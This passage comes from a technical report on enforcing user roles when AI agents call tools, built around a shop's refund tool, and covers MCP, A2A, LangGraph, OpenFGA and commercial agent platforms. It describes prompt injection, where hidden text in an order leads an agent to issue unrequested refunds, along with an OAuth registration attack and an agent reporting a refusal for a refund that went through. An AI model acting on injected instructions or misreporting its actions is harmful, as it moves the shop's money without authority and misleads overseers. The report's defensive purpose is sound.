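- its scopes include "refunds:write", and
- the user whom the token identifies has permission to refund that order.

The third condition is the CheckAccess test from the NIST model, applied to the person instead of the service account. A scope limits what the application may do for the user, while a role limits what the user may do at all. The agent should be able to do only what both allow.

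The shop can also apply the role at the authorisation server, by issuing the "refunds:write" scope only to managers. The MCP server then only needs to check the scope. This is simpler, but the shop has to configure it, because MCP's specification doesn't cover the inner workings of the authorisation server. This approach also fixes the decision at login, so a demoted manager's token may keep working until it expires, unless the shop can revoke it. Looking up the role on each call avoids this delay.

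| What the shop checks | A clerk asks for a refund | Hidden text asks for a refund while a manager wants a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Valid token only | Refund issued | Refund issued |
| Valid token and scope; users can accept any scope | Clerk sees a consent screen and can accept | Manager sees a consent screen, unless the token already has the scope |
| Valid token, scope and role | Refused | Manager sees a consent screen, unless the token already has the scope |

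The last column shows why the scope is worth checking even where the role check is sound. The consent screen, like an approval pause, gives the manager a chance to notice a refund that nobody requested. But if the manager issued a refund through the agent an hour earlier, the token may still carry the scope, and the hidden instruction would then succeed without a consent screen. Even a fresh consent covers refunds in general, whereas one of Hardy's capabilities could cover a single order.

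All of this assumes that the token identifies a person. The specification also lets clients act on their own behalf, with tokens issued to the application itself. With such a token, the shop is again using a shared service account, as it was at the start. A server that enforces the third condition would have to refuse refund requests made with this token, because there is no user whose role it could look up.

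### Which scope goes with which tool?

The MCP specification defines how a server reports that a scope is missing, and allows the required scopes to depend on the arguments of the request. It does not assign scopes to tools, so the developer decides what the scopes are, which tools need them and where the code checks them.

The documentation for MCP Apps, an extension to the protocol, describes two arrangements. With per-server authorisation, every request needs a valid token. With per-tool authorisation, public tools work without a token and only protected ones start the OAuth exchange. At the support desk, the shop could leave a tool for opening hours public and protect the refund tool. Either arrangement could still let the clerk use the refund tool, because requiring a token does not mean requiring a manager's token.

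Model Context Protocol's *Tool Scopes Working Group Meeting* (February 2026) states that there was no guidance on how to define, manage or challenge tool scopes, so implementations relied entirely on individual developers. It gives the example of GitHub's MCP server, where GitHub put its own scope check in front of the standard MCP library. The check and the library both have to read each message, and some scopes cannot be matched to a tool without looking at the arguments.

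Timing makes this harder because servers were moving towards opening a response stream as soon as a tool call arrives, and a server may be unable to return a 403 once the response has begun. If a refund tool detects a missing scope halfway through a call, it can still return an error but may not be able to trigger a step-up. The working group therefore wanted a check earlier in the call.

The July revision of MCP requires requests over HTTP to carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway or other software in front of the server can authorise a call without opening the message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This is enough to enforce a rule such as "clerks may not call the refund tool", but checking the amount or region still requires reading the call's arguments.

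The server also needs the record that the arguments refer to. Since July, MCP has had no sessions of its own, so a server that has to remember something between calls can give the model an identifier to send back later. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that an identifier on a request, such as a shopping cart's number, is not evidence that the agent may use it. The server has to check ownership against the caller's identity on every call. In the shop's case, the order number in a refund call identifies the order, and the server must look up whether this manager covers that order's region.

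Coarse scopes have already caused problems with GitHub's MCP server. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) reports that users gave the server's tools blanket access to act for them. The tools could then read and write across private and public repositories, and malicious or compromised tools could copy private content into public view. The user had authorised each access, and the harm came from combining them.

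One remedy is to have separate programs handle reads and writes. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a GitHub setup for automated workflows that runs the MCP server read-only, sends writes through a separate job with its own permissions, and limits the agent to seeing tools on an allow-list. The shop could do the same by leaving the refund tool off the support server and having the agent send refund requests to a separate program that checks the requester's role.

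### Optional, and only over HTTP

The MCP specification makes authorisation optional, so a server without it can still comply with the protocol. Servers that offer authorisation over HTTP "should" follow the OAuth rules, which is a weaker requirement in standards than "must".

The rules also leave out local servers. Many MCP servers run as programs on the user's own computer and exchange messages with the agent application through standard input and output (stdio). The specification says these servers should not use the OAuth procedure and should instead take credentials from their environment, usually a key in the computer's settings. Calls to these servers therefore carry no token, and the servers do not return a 403 response.

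This is reasonable for one person with one computer, who supplies a key to their own account. But if the shop installs a local payment server on each clerk's machine and puts the shop's payment key in the settings, every clerk has the key's full authority, either through the agent or by copying the key. To make a local server safe for clerks, the shop would have to issue each clerk a key that the payment system itself limits.

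In guidance published in May 2026, the NSA criticised MCP for not defining how to associate a session with an identity and for having no way to exchange RBAC permissions when a connection starts. It added that many implementations omit authentication, and that those that have it often lack any role-based enforcement. The July revision of MCP removed sessions, so part of the first criticism is out of date. The authorisation changes in its release announcement do not include a way to exchange roles.

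It is not obvious that these protocols should carry roles, because a payment company's MCP server cannot interpret a shop's "manager" role unless the two first agree on what it means. Scopes avoid this problem by letting each server define its own labels. However, the shop must then translate its roles into each server's scopes, and MCP offers no standard way to do that. A later section describes an extension for company-managed sign-in that gives employers more control over these connections.

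### What the revisions changed

MCP names its revisions by date. The first, from November 2024, required no authentication for remote servers. Later revisions made the OAuth procedure steadily stricter, but the stricter rules apply only to implementations that use OAuth.

| Revision | Main changes to authorisation |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | An authorisation framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| 18 June 2025 | MCP servers treated as OAuth resource servers; a standard way to find the authorisation server; tokens bound to one server |
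| 25 November 2025 | Published client descriptions preferred over Dynamic Client Registration; requests for further scopes as they become necessary |
| 28 July 2026 | Checks on which authorisation server sent a reply; client credentials tied to the server that issued them; Dynamic Client Registration deprecated |

The March text of the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification makes authorisation optional and excludes stdio servers from it. Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth 2.1 as mandatory for HTTP connections from March 2025, but that is true only of servers that choose to have authorisation.

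The July changes address a risk of connecting one client to many servers. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a typical deployment can span several systems and organisations. Suppose the support application connects to the shop's server and to a tool server run by an attacker, each with its own authorisation server. The attacker may be able to trick the client into sending it a code that the shop's authorisation server issued. To prevent this, the client now records which authorisation server it chose and compares that with the name in the reply before it redeems the code. Authorisation servers should include their name but don't yet have to, so the protection is incomplete. The maintainers expect a future revision to require the name.

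These improvements concern how a client gets a token and where the token works. A shop that upgraded its server through every revision and changed nothing else would still issue the clerk's refund. The next revision is due on 30 March 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol blog.

### How deployed servers behave

Zhou and colleagues carried out the largest live measurement of MCP authentication so far. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, for signs of MCP servers and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one the message that opens an MCP connection and counted the 7,973 that responded correctly as live servers. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 of these by hand and found one that was not an MCP server.

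| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A static key is a fixed password for software. It can belong to one person, but using it doesn't require a login, and a whole team can share it. Only the OAuth servers, under a third of the total, had a standard way to link a request to an individual's account.

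The figure for servers with no authentication probably overstates the risk. Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of these servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive behind them. But one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports a higher figure, with 380 of 414 tested servers (91.8%) not using OAuth. The figure comes from four rounds of measurement in July 2026. Padilla, an independent researcher, gathered candidates from eleven sources, including code repositories, package registries and directories of MCP servers. This produced 640 confirmed servers, and Padilla ran security tests on a subset of them.

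That number is comparable with Zhou and colleagues' 69.55%, not the 40.55% above, because a server without OAuth may still require a static key. The remaining difference may come from where each study looked. Directories and code repositories contain many hobby projects, and 41.6% of the servers that Padilla confirmed in the third round had disappeared by the fourth, three days later. Zhou and colleagues' sample is also more than ten times larger, so their figures are the better guide to servers on the public internet. Both studies miss local servers and those inside company networks, where an internal support desk would probably keep its tools.

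OAuth did not guarantee a secure login either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. Flaws in Dynamic Client Registration affected 96.6% of the servers. Typically, the authorisation server lets anyone register an application with any return address. An attacker registers an application that returns to their own site, then sends the victim a login link. The victim logs in at the genuine page, and the server sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token with the victim's access. At the support desk, an attacker who tricked a manager this way could pass a role check that was working correctly.

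The 119 servers are not a fair sample of all OAuth deployments. The researchers picked them from 1,118 that advertised Dynamic Client Registration, and had to drop 316 servers, likely among the better protected, because strict company access controls kept the researchers out. The result shows that these flaws are common where strangers can register applications, which supports the July decision to phase out Dynamic Client Registration.

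Neither study counted how many servers check a user's role before running a tool. An outside scan can't easily measure this because it would need accounts with different roles on each server. The share of servers that would refuse the clerk's refund is therefore unknown, and the 30.45% is only the share that use OAuth to control access.

### Agent2Agent

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for handing work from one agent to another. Google introduced it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Suppose the shop's payment company runs its own agent, and the support agent passes complaints that involve money to that agent.

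Under version 0.3 of the A2A specification, from July 2025, each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its skills and the kinds of credential it accepts, such as an API key, an OAuth token or a client certificate. The calling agent obtains the credential outside A2A and sends it with each request. The receiving agent must authenticate every request, but its developer decides what an authenticated caller may do.

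A2A thus prescribes less than MCP about how to get a token, but leaves the final decision in the same place. An Agent Card can state which credentials and scopes a particular skill requires, which is close to what MCP's working group wanted for tools. If the receiving agent needs another credential partway through a task, it can mark the task as "auth-required" and wait for the caller to supply one. This resembles step-up authorisation and has the same weakness if the person who supplies the credential is the one who lacks permission.

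To reject the clerk's refund, the payment company's agent must be able to identify the user behind the request as a clerk. If the support agent authenticates with its own credential, requests from clerks and managers look identical. A statement in the message that the user is a manager is not proof, because the support agent's model wrote it.

A2A skills are also a poor place to check the clerk's role. An MCP client calls a named tool with definite arguments, but an A2A request can be as loose as "please resolve this complaint". A scope for the complaints skill would let the clerk's request through before the payment agent had decided on a refund. The payment company would therefore need to check the role at its own refund tool, and the clerk's verified identity would have to reach that tool through both agents.

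## How do developers build role checks themselves?

To make the support agent refuse the clerk's refund, a developer has to pass the clerk's verified identity from the login to the refund, then check it against the shop's rules at a point the agent cannot bypass. LangGraph, LangChain's open-source agent framework, helps with the first step. LangChain's Agent Server, which hosts LangGraph agents, also has hooks for access rules, but none of them covers tool calls.

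### What LangGraph's handlers protect

LangChain's *Authentication & access control* describes two kinds of function that developers can add to Agent Server. An authentication handler runs on every request. It checks the credential, such as a signed login token, and returns a record of the user. The record must contain a user ID, and the developer can add a role or a list of permissions. An authorisation handler then receives this record and the request's details. It can allow or deny the request, or return a filter, such as "owner equals this user", that limits which stored items the request can reach.

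| Resource | What it is | A rule the shop might write |
|---|---|---|
| Threads | Conversations, including the agent's runs in them | Clerks can open only their own |
| Assistants | Saved configurations of an agent | Only administrators can create or change one |
| Crons | Runs that start on a schedule | Only managers can create one |
| Store | Memory that lasts across conversations | Each user's data sits under that user's ID |

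Tool calls are not among the protected resources. The closest protected action is starting a run, and its handler finishes before the model chooses a tool. The clerk is allowed to start runs, so the server allows this one, and no handler checks the agent's later call to the refund tool. The handlers control access to the platform and keep users' data separate, but they don't limit what the agent does for the clerk.

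Agent Server's defaults are permissive. It requires an API key on LangChain's own cloud, but a self-hosted server has no authentication until the developer adds it, according to LangChain. An authentication handler alone keeps out anyone who isn't logged in but still lets every logged-in user reach every resource. If no authorisation handler matches a request, the server accepts it, according to LangChain's *auth*.

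The server also treats an empty result from a handler as permission. A Python function that ends without a return statement produces this result, so a developer who writes the owner filter but forgets to return it gives every user access to every conversation.

It is safer to write a general handler that denies everything, then add specific handlers for what the shop allows. In LangChain's example, users can create, read and search their own threads. The example has no rule for starting a run, so under the documented order of handlers, the server would refuse to run the agent. A developer would notice this in the first test. With the accepting default, the same omission would let everyone start runs without any visible error.

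By default, a request marked as coming from Studio, LangChain's tool for testing agents, can use a workspace API key instead of going through the shop's own login check. LangChain's *disable_studio_auth* describes the setting that sends all requests through the custom handler.

The licence also limits who can use these handlers. The LangGraph library is open source, but LangChain's *LangGraph API* lists the server package under the Elastic License 2.0. According to Elastic, this licence lets people use and modify the code but not offer it to others as a hosted service or bypass its licence keys. LangChain's *INVALID LICENSE* explains that even a self-hosted server needs an enterprise licence or an API key to start. Developers who run only the free library inside their own web server have to write their own equivalent of the handlers.

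Agent Server mainly supplies the refund check with the user's identity. It attaches the user record to the run, and a tool can read the record through a parameter that the framework hides from the model. LangChain notes that the record is missing when the tool runs outside Agent Server, such as in local testing. A check that refuses only users it identifies as clerks would then allow every call, so the refund tool should also refuse when it finds no user.

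### Four places to put the check

In the pseudocode below, "user" is the record from the verified login. The application sets it, and the model cannot change it, as LangChain's *How to pass run time values to a tool* recommends.

The shop can hide the refund tool from clerks before the model runs:

```
tools = [read_order, send_email]
if user.role == "manager":
    tools.add(issue_refund)
reply = model.run(messages, tools)
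```

Filtering the tool list takes little work and makes the model less likely to offer the clerk a refund that the shop would refuse, but it is a weak security control. *Are dynamic tool lists allowed when using create_agent?*, a discussion on LangChain's forum, explains that the tools the model can see are separate from the tools the program can execute. Filtering shortens only the model's list. If the model calls the refund tool anyway, perhaps because its name appears earlier in the conversation, the program may still run it.

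The check can go inside the tool instead:

```
function issue_refund(order_id, amount):     # values from the model
    if user is missing or user.role != "manager": refuse
    order = orders.find(order_id)
    if order.region != user.region: refuse
    if amount > user.refund_limit: refuse
    payments.refund(order_id, amount)
```

This check covers every call to the tool. Because the function looks up the order itself, it can enforce the regional rule without relying on the model's description of the order. The drawback is that developers have to repeat the check in each tool. In a shop with forty tools, they could forget it in any one of them, and they have to edit many of the tools when the shop's policy changes.

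A policy engine keeps the rules in one place, outside the agent's code. LangChain's *Custom middleware* documents hooks that run around each tool call, where the developer can consult the engine:

```
around every tool call:
    facts = look_up_facts(call)     # such as the order's region
    answer = policy.check(user.id, call.tool, call.arguments, facts)
    if answer != "allow": refuse
    run the tool
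```

OpenFGA, an open-source engine based on the relationship model of Google's Zanzibar, stores facts about who is connected to what. OpenFGA's *Authorization for MCP Servers* links users to groups, groups to roles and roles to tools. For the shop, a manager called Dana would need three entries:

- Dana is a member of the managers group.
- Members of the managers group have the manager role.
- Holders of the manager role can call the refund tool.

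When the agent checks whether Dana can call the refund tool, the engine follows these links and returns yes. It finds no such path for a clerk, so it returns no. The first two entries serve as user assignment in the NIST model, and the last serves as permission assignment. This simple version has no sessions, so all of Dana's roles always apply.

OpenFGA can also attach a condition to an entry. For example, the shop could let a clerk issue refunds for one hour while the managers are in a meeting. The engine checks whether the current time is before the start of the grant plus its duration. The application supplies the current time with each check, so it has to use its own clock and not a value from the model.

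Open Policy Agent and Amazon's policy language Cedar evaluate written rules against the facts in each request. This suits a rule about amounts, while OpenFGA's stored relationships suit a rule about which clerk looks after which customer. Any of these engines can give a wrong answer if the application sends the wrong identity or facts. The shop also has to keep the engine's data current, because a demoted manager remains a manager in OpenFGA until someone deletes the entry. If the engine doesn't respond, the hook should refuse the call.

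The last option is to let the payment system decide, using the clerk's or manager's own credential:

```
function issue_refund(order_id, amount):
    token = vault.token_for(user.id)
    payments.refund(order_id, amount, token)
```

LangChain's *Add custom authentication* describes how an agent can call other services with the user's own tokens. The authentication handler fetches the user's tokens for services such as GitHub and Jira from a secret store, and the agent's code reads them from the run. If a clerk has no refund permission in the payment system, that system rejects the agent's refund request even if the agent's developer forgot to add a role check.

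Neo4j's *From Identity Vacuum to Identity Driven Access Control* applies the idea to the Neo4j database. Each tool call carries the human user's login token, and the MCP server forwards it to the database. The database verifies the token, reads the user's groups from it, maps them to a database role and runs the query with that role's permissions. The model can write any query without gaining more access than the user has. However, MCP forbids servers from forwarding a client's token, so the shop would need a separate database token that still identifies the clerk.

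The four placements differ most when something other than the plain clerk's request goes wrong:

| Where the check is | Clerk asks for a refund | Manager exceeds a refund limit | Agent reaches the payment system through a general web-request tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool hidden from the model | Usually prevented, but a call may still run | Missed | Missed |
| Inside the refund tool | Refused | Refused | Missed |
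| Policy engine around every tool call | Refused | Refused if the rule tests the amount | Refused only if a rule covers such requests |
| Payment system, with the user's credential | Refused | Refused if the payment system stores the limit | Refused if the agent has no other payment credential |

The user's own credential gives the most complete protection, but many outside services offer a business only one account, with no separate permissions for clerks and managers. With such a service, the shop would have to check the role inside the refund tool or in a hook around it, and could also hide the tool from clerks.

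Hidden text in an order can still trigger a refund during a manager's session, wherever the shop puts the role check. Besides pausing for approval, the shop can choose the agent's tools by task as well as by role. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends that an agent first plan its steps and then receive only the tools needed for each step. The user's role limits which tools the agent can receive at all. When a manager asks for a summary, the agent would get only the tool for reading orders. Hidden text could not then make it issue a refund, as long as the program also refuses to execute tools outside the current step.

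### Limits on amounts and totals

A rule that managers may refund up to £100 seems to need only a comparison with the amount in the call. But a manager, or an agent following hidden instructions, could make ten refunds of £90. The shop probably wants a limit on the total:

refunds already issued today + this refund ≤ daily limit

The tool has to take the running total from the shop's records, because the model could leave out earlier refunds. It also has to handle simultaneous calls, since LangChain notes that models can call several tools in parallel. If the daily limit is £100 and the agent requests two £90 refunds at once, both checks may read a total of zero before either refund is recorded, and both would pass. The tool therefore has to check the total and reserve the amount in a single database transaction, so that the second check counts the first refund.

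A check sometimes also needs to hold an action for approval instead of allowing or refusing it. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) gives the example of a software deployment that is within the agent's role and exposes no protected data, but should wait for approval if it happens after hours. The paper proposes two levels of policy. The data owner sets the maximum permissions, and an agent's developer can only reduce them. At the shop, the finance department could cap refunds at £500 and the support team could lower its agent's cap to £100. If the team set the agent's cap to £1,000 instead, the £500 limit would still apply.

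### Documents the model reads

A refund tool acts on one order, but a search tool may collect passages from thousands of documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds passages related to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. It often finds them by comparing vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent each passage's meaning. Suppose the shop indexes its returns policy together with fraud notes that only managers may read. A clerk asks why a customer's refund failed, the search finds a fraud note, and the agent quotes it. A rule about tool names would not prevent this, because the clerk is allowed to use the search tool.

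*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that vector databases were first released without the access controls that relational databases had developed over forty years. Early releases of several had no authentication. The vectors also need protection, because researchers have shown that software can reconstruct most of a passage's text from its vector. Filtering the agent's search results would therefore protect little if the clerk could read the shop's vector database directly.

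The simplest filter runs after the search and removes passages the user isn't allowed to read, which can leave few or no results. Suppose a clerk is allowed to read 5% of the index and the search returns the ten closest passages. If the permitted passages are as relevant as the others, on average 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 passages will remain. To end up with ten, the search would have to fetch about 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200.

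*Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) compares this with building a separate index for each role. Separate indexes avoid searching forbidden passages, but a passage that five roles share is stored five times. Users with several roles add to the duplication, because each combination of roles might need its own index. The paper recommends separate partitions for queries that are allowed to reach only a small part of the data, and a filtered common index for broader ones.

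The filter has to run before the passages reach the model. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, notes that ordinary permission rules can hardly constrain what a model writes once it has read the text. It describes systems that check permissions again after retrieval and remove names or trade secrets that the user may not see. Such removal depends on software recognising what is sensitive, so it is safer as an addition to document permissions than as a replacement. The second permission check is also useful because an index usually holds a copy of each document's permissions, which is out of date from the moment someone changes the original until the next update.

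Conversations and stored memory can leak the same information. If a manager shares a thread with a clerk, the clerk may be able to read fraud notes that the agent retrieved earlier for the manager. LangGraph's handlers can restrict threads to their owners and file each user's stored memory under a label that begins with the user's ID. These labels need checking on every route to the data. LangChain recently fixed a flaw that let the agent's own code use a malformed label to read or change data under another label. The memory store's web interface already rejected such labels.

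### Common mistakes

Access rules that are each correct can still leave gaps when developers combine them. In LangGraph, the server runs only the most specific handler that matches a request. Suppose the shop's general handler rejects suspended employees, and a developer adds a handler for creating threads that checks only for write permission. The new handler replaces the general one for that action, so a suspended clerk with write permission can create threads again.

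The order of precedence for handlers is easy to misread, and LangChain gets it wrong in its own guide. The guide's example has a general handler that rejects everything and another that covers all actions on threads. LangChain says a request to update a thread would go to the general handler. But under the order of precedence on the same page, it would go to the thread handler, which would let owners update their threads.

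To avoid the problem in LangGraph, the shop can put the suspension check in a shared function and call it from every handler. *Agentao* (2026) describes an agent runtime that instead evaluates certain denials before the ordinary rules, so that a broader permission cannot override them.

Another mistake is to check permissions when listing tools but not when running them. With OpenFGA, an MCP server can look up which tools a user may call and list only those. But a clerk with the right software can still call an unlisted refund tool directly, without involving a model, so the server needs to repeat the check on every call. The MCP proxy in *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) checks at both points.

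A default setting can unintentionally bring back a shared service account. LangChain warns that without a custom authentication handler, LangGraph identifies only the owner of the API key, usually the developer. A role check would then use the developer's role for every clerk and manager. Langflow, a visual tool for building agents, has a similar problem because its API keys carry the privileges of the user who created them. If an administrator creates the key for the shop's support page, requests from that page have administrator privileges.

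Sub-agents create a further gap when a developer splits the support agent into one agent that sorts complaints and several that handle them, and gives them all the same tools for convenience. An agent that only needs to draft apologies can then issue refunds. A platform can make such broad access the default. In Solace's system, according to *Configuring Tools*, permission to use an agent includes every built-in tool on that agent, except some with outside effects, such as sending email. Hiding the refund tool from the sorting agent is also not enough if that agent can pass the complaint to another that still has the tool. *Prompts Don't Protect* states that its proxy cannot stop attacks that go through downstream agents with broader permissions. As with A2A, the user's verified identity has to reach the refund tool.

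Background jobs are harder because nobody is logged in when they run. A manager might schedule the agent to refund late deliveries every night, then move to another department. LangChain explains how to schedule such runs but not whose authority they run under. In *Not able to schedule Crons using Langgraph SDK*, a forum thread from November 2025, a developer reported that scheduled runs skipped the authentication handler but still reached the authorisation handler. The log showed a stored user ID with an empty list of permissions. This is one person's experience with an older version, but it suggests that developers should not expect a fresh login check on each run.

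When a scheduled run starts, Solace checks whether its creator has permission to use the agent. That would stop the nightly refunds if the manager had lost access to the agent, but not if the manager had become a clerk who may still use it. The refund tool should therefore look up the creator's current role on each run. For jobs that should continue after an employee leaves, the shop could create a separate identity that can issue only late-delivery refunds, and name someone responsible for it.

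### Tests that reveal the mistakes

Tests of these controls should call the tools and servers directly, without a model. A model may decline a clerk's refund because of its prompt, and the test would then pass even though the software has no check. The tester should also look at the payment system's records, since an agent can report that it refused a refund that went through. Some checks can only be tested on a deployed server, because LangGraph's information about the logged-in user is missing in local runs.

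| Mistake | Test | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| A specific handler replaces a general one | Suspend an account, then use its token to try every action on every resource | The server refuses them all |
| Permissions checked only when listing tools | Send a refund call by name with a clerk's token | The server refuses, and the payment system receives nothing |
| Shared service account | Have a clerk and a manager read the same order through the agent, then compare the logs | The logs identify two people |
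| Sub-agents have every tool | In a clerk's session, attempt a refund through each sub-agent | Every attempt fails |
| Background job keeps old authority | Have a manager schedule a refund, then demote the manager before it runs | The job starts but the refund fails |
| Missing user counts as permission | Call the refund tool with no user record | The tool refuses |
| Parallel calls exceed a limit | Send two refunds at once that are within the limit separately but not together | Only one succeeds |
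| Search ignores permissions | Put a unique nonsense word in a manager-only document and search for it as a clerk | The word never appears in the model's input |

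## What do the paid tiers of agent platforms add?

Paid tiers mainly add control over which staff may view, change, run and deploy agents on the platform. In LangSmith Fleet and ChatGPT Enterprise, a person's role can also affect which outside tools an agent may use for that person. With most other paid tiers, a shop can buy role-based access control and its agent can still issue a refund that the clerk who requested it isn't allowed to make.

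### LangSmith's three plans

LangSmith is LangChain's commercial platform for recording, testing and deploying agents. Its organisation roles cover billing, members and the creation of workspaces, while its workspace roles cover the agents and data inside each workspace. The roles available depend on the customer's plan. LangChain's *Plans for teams of any size* lists the plan prices, which exclude usage charges.

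| Plan | Price | Organisation roles | Workspace roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Free, one seat | Every user is an Organization Admin | Every user is a Workspace Admin |
| Plus | $39 per seat a month | All available | Every member is a Workspace Admin |
| Enterprise | Negotiated | All available | All built-in roles, custom roles and attribute policies |

This does little harm on the Developer plan, which has only one seat. Plus has no seat limit. If the shop put forty people on it, it would pay 40 × $39 = $1,560 a month before usage, and all forty would be workspace administrators. Any of them could read every recorded customer conversation, change the deployed agent or delete the record of what it did. The shop could keep someone out of the workspace, but it couldn't give them read-only access.

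Enterprise adds a Workspace Viewer, who can only read, and a Workspace Editor, who can change most things but can't delete recorded runs or manage members. Customers can also build their own roles from individual permissions. These cover the following resources, among others:

| Resource | What a permission can allow | Why the shop might restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Traces, the step-by-step records of an agent's runs | Reading, creating, sharing or deleting them | They contain customers' messages |
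| Datasets of test examples | Reading, changing, sharing or cloning them | Staff may copy real orders into them |
| Deployments | Creating, changing or deleting a hosted agent | A change could give the agent a refund tool |
| API keys | Creating or deleting a workspace's keys | A key lets a program act in the workspace |
| MCP servers | Adding them, changing them or using their tools | A server may move money |

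Some of these permissions are narrow enough that a custom role can let a developer see that a run failed without seeing its inputs or outputs. LangSmith also applies attenuation to keys. If someone who can manage keys but not the whole workspace creates a key, that key can't have more permissions than its creator.

None of the first four permissions limits what a deployed agent does for a clerk. Even if the shop made every clerk a Viewer in LangSmith, the support agent would still send refunds with its service account. A clerk may not have a LangSmith account at all, since the shop's own chat page can call the agent. The access handlers described in the previous section are separate from these roles, but they don't limit what the agent does for a clerk either.

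### Attribute policies

Enterprise customers can refine roles with attribute-based policies. Each policy allows or denies a permission on resources with certain tags, such as projects tagged as production, and administrators attach it to roles or groups of users. All the conditions within one rule must match, but if a policy has several rules, any one is enough. According to LangChain, the system combines policies and roles in this way:

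access = no deny policy matches, and (a role grants the permission or an allow policy matches)

Allow policies therefore only add access. Suppose the shop wants contractors to read test projects but not production ones. If their role already lets them read every project, an allow policy for test projects changes nothing. The shop must either remove that permission from the role or write a deny policy for production.

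A rule that denies access based on tags can also fail when a project has no tags. LangSmith's software library can create a project automatically when an agent sends the project's first trace, but it can't tag projects created this way. A rule that denies access to projects tagged "production" doesn't match an untagged project, so contractors could read the new traces until someone added the tag. LangChain recommends creating the project with its tags before sending any traces. A deny policy can also block untagged projects by using a condition that treats a missing tag as a match.

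Policies can also select individual traces within a project by their metadata. For example, the shop could label each trace with the ID of the employee allowed to see it, and a rule could let people read a trace only if their ID matches the label. A service key has no user ID, so a request made with one never matches. An allow rule then grants nothing, which is safe, but a deny rule that depends on the user's ID doesn't block the request.

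### Fleet, where roles reach the tools

Fleet is the part of LangSmith where staff build agents by describing them in ordinary language. LangChain's *Access and oversight* describes role-based control over the MCP servers and built-in integrations, such as Gmail and Slack, that Fleet agents use. The May 2026 version, *Access & oversight*, defines the "invoke" permission as executing tools from those servers and integrations. This permission is much closer to the check missing from the clerk's refund than a rule about who may read traces would be. Role-based control over these servers and integrations is available only on the Enterprise plan.

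A role with this permission can use every MCP server and integration in the workspace. To separate clerks from managers, the shop would need tags as well as roles. It could put the refund tool on its own MCP server, tag that server "payments" and attach a deny policy to the clerk role. Clerks could still read orders through a second server. The tags apply to whole servers, so these rules couldn't separate the two tools if they were on the same server. The rules also don't check the amount or region of a refund.

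The builder of a Fleet agent chooses whose credentials it uses and can't change this later. LangChain's *Agent identity* describes two kinds of agent, "Assistants" and "Claws". An Assistant uses the accounts of the person talking to it, while a Claw uses accounts that its owner connected, regardless of who is talking to it.

An Assistant would request the clerk's refund using the clerk's login, so the payment system could refuse the refund. A Claw would use its owner's login, so the refund would go through if the owner is a manager.

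Claws meet a real need. LangChain says people didn't want colleagues to reach their private documents through a shared agent, so they created dedicated accounts for the agent in services such as Notion. Everyone who used the agent then shared those accounts, which protects the owner's documents but recreates the shared service account.

The shop can't always choose an Assistant, because agents that people reach through channels such as Slack, or that run on a schedule, need fixed credentials. LangChain's guides describe the role check in terms of "a user's role" but don't specify whose role counts when a clerk messages a Claw in Slack. Before relying on the role check, the shop should send a Claw a Slack message from a clerk's account and look at the payment system's records.

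### CrewAI's grants

CrewAI AMP is the commercial platform built around the CrewAI framework. Its access roles are separate from the framework's prompt roles. CrewAI builds access from grants, each of which has three parts:

grant = (principal, role, scope)

The principal is a person, a team or a service account. The scope is either the whole organisation or one resource, such as a single automation (CrewAI's term for a deployed agent workflow). In CrewAI's example, the support team has the Automation Operator role on an automation called Ticket Triage. The role would let team members run Ticket Triage but give them no access to the company's other automations.

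Most resources in CrewAI have the same levels of access. A Viewer can see the resource, an Operator can use it, an Editor can change it, and an Admin can also share or delete it. A separate Creator role lets people make new resources, and whoever creates a resource becomes its Admin. CrewAI maintains the list of roles, and customers can no longer write their own, as they could in the system this one replaced.

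A person has all the access granted to them directly or through their teams, and no rule can override a grant. A clerk who has access to an automation both directly and through a team therefore keeps it when removed from the team. Organisation-wide grants also cover resources created later. If clerks can operate every automation and the finance department deploys one for payroll next month, the clerks can run that one too.

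CrewAI's *Plans for every stage* lists role-based access control and single sign-on only under Enterprise, which has no published price. The free Basic plan allows two automations and fifty runs a month, so it suits a trial better than a working support desk.

No grant in CrewAI's guide limits what a running automation may do. A service account in AMP identifies a script that calls CrewAI's own interface, not the automation that the script starts. One administrative role controls "application access policies", which the guide does not explain. As of July 2026, the organisation-wide policies in CrewAI's *Agent Control Plane Overview* covered only the redaction of personal data and limits on cost. The cost limits applied to the agents' model usage, not to the money they refund.

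In the refund example, the shop would make clerks Automation Operators on the support automation because they need to run it. When a clerk starts a run, AMP would check that grant and allow the run. The automation would then call the refund tool with the deployment's credential, and the refund would go through.

Two settings outside the role system could help. CrewAI's *Tools & Integrations* describes a page where the shop can choose which actions a deployed automation may use in each connected service. Switching off refunds there would block managers as well as the clerk. The other setting passes a token for the requester, so the automation uses that person's accounts. CrewAI also documents a fallback to the deployment's default token. If that fallback applied to a clerk's request, the automation would use the shared credential again, so the shop should make sure the default token can't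 issue refunds.

An approval step would not reliably help either. Automation Operator, the lowest role for automations, lets a user both run them and answer their requests for human approval. A clerk with this role could ask for a refund and then approve it. According to CrewAI's documentation, the older system had separate permissions for running an automation and for responding to such requests. The shop could have given clerks the first and managers the second, a basic form of separation of duty. The new roles are simpler to administer but don't offer this split.

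### ChatGPT workspaces

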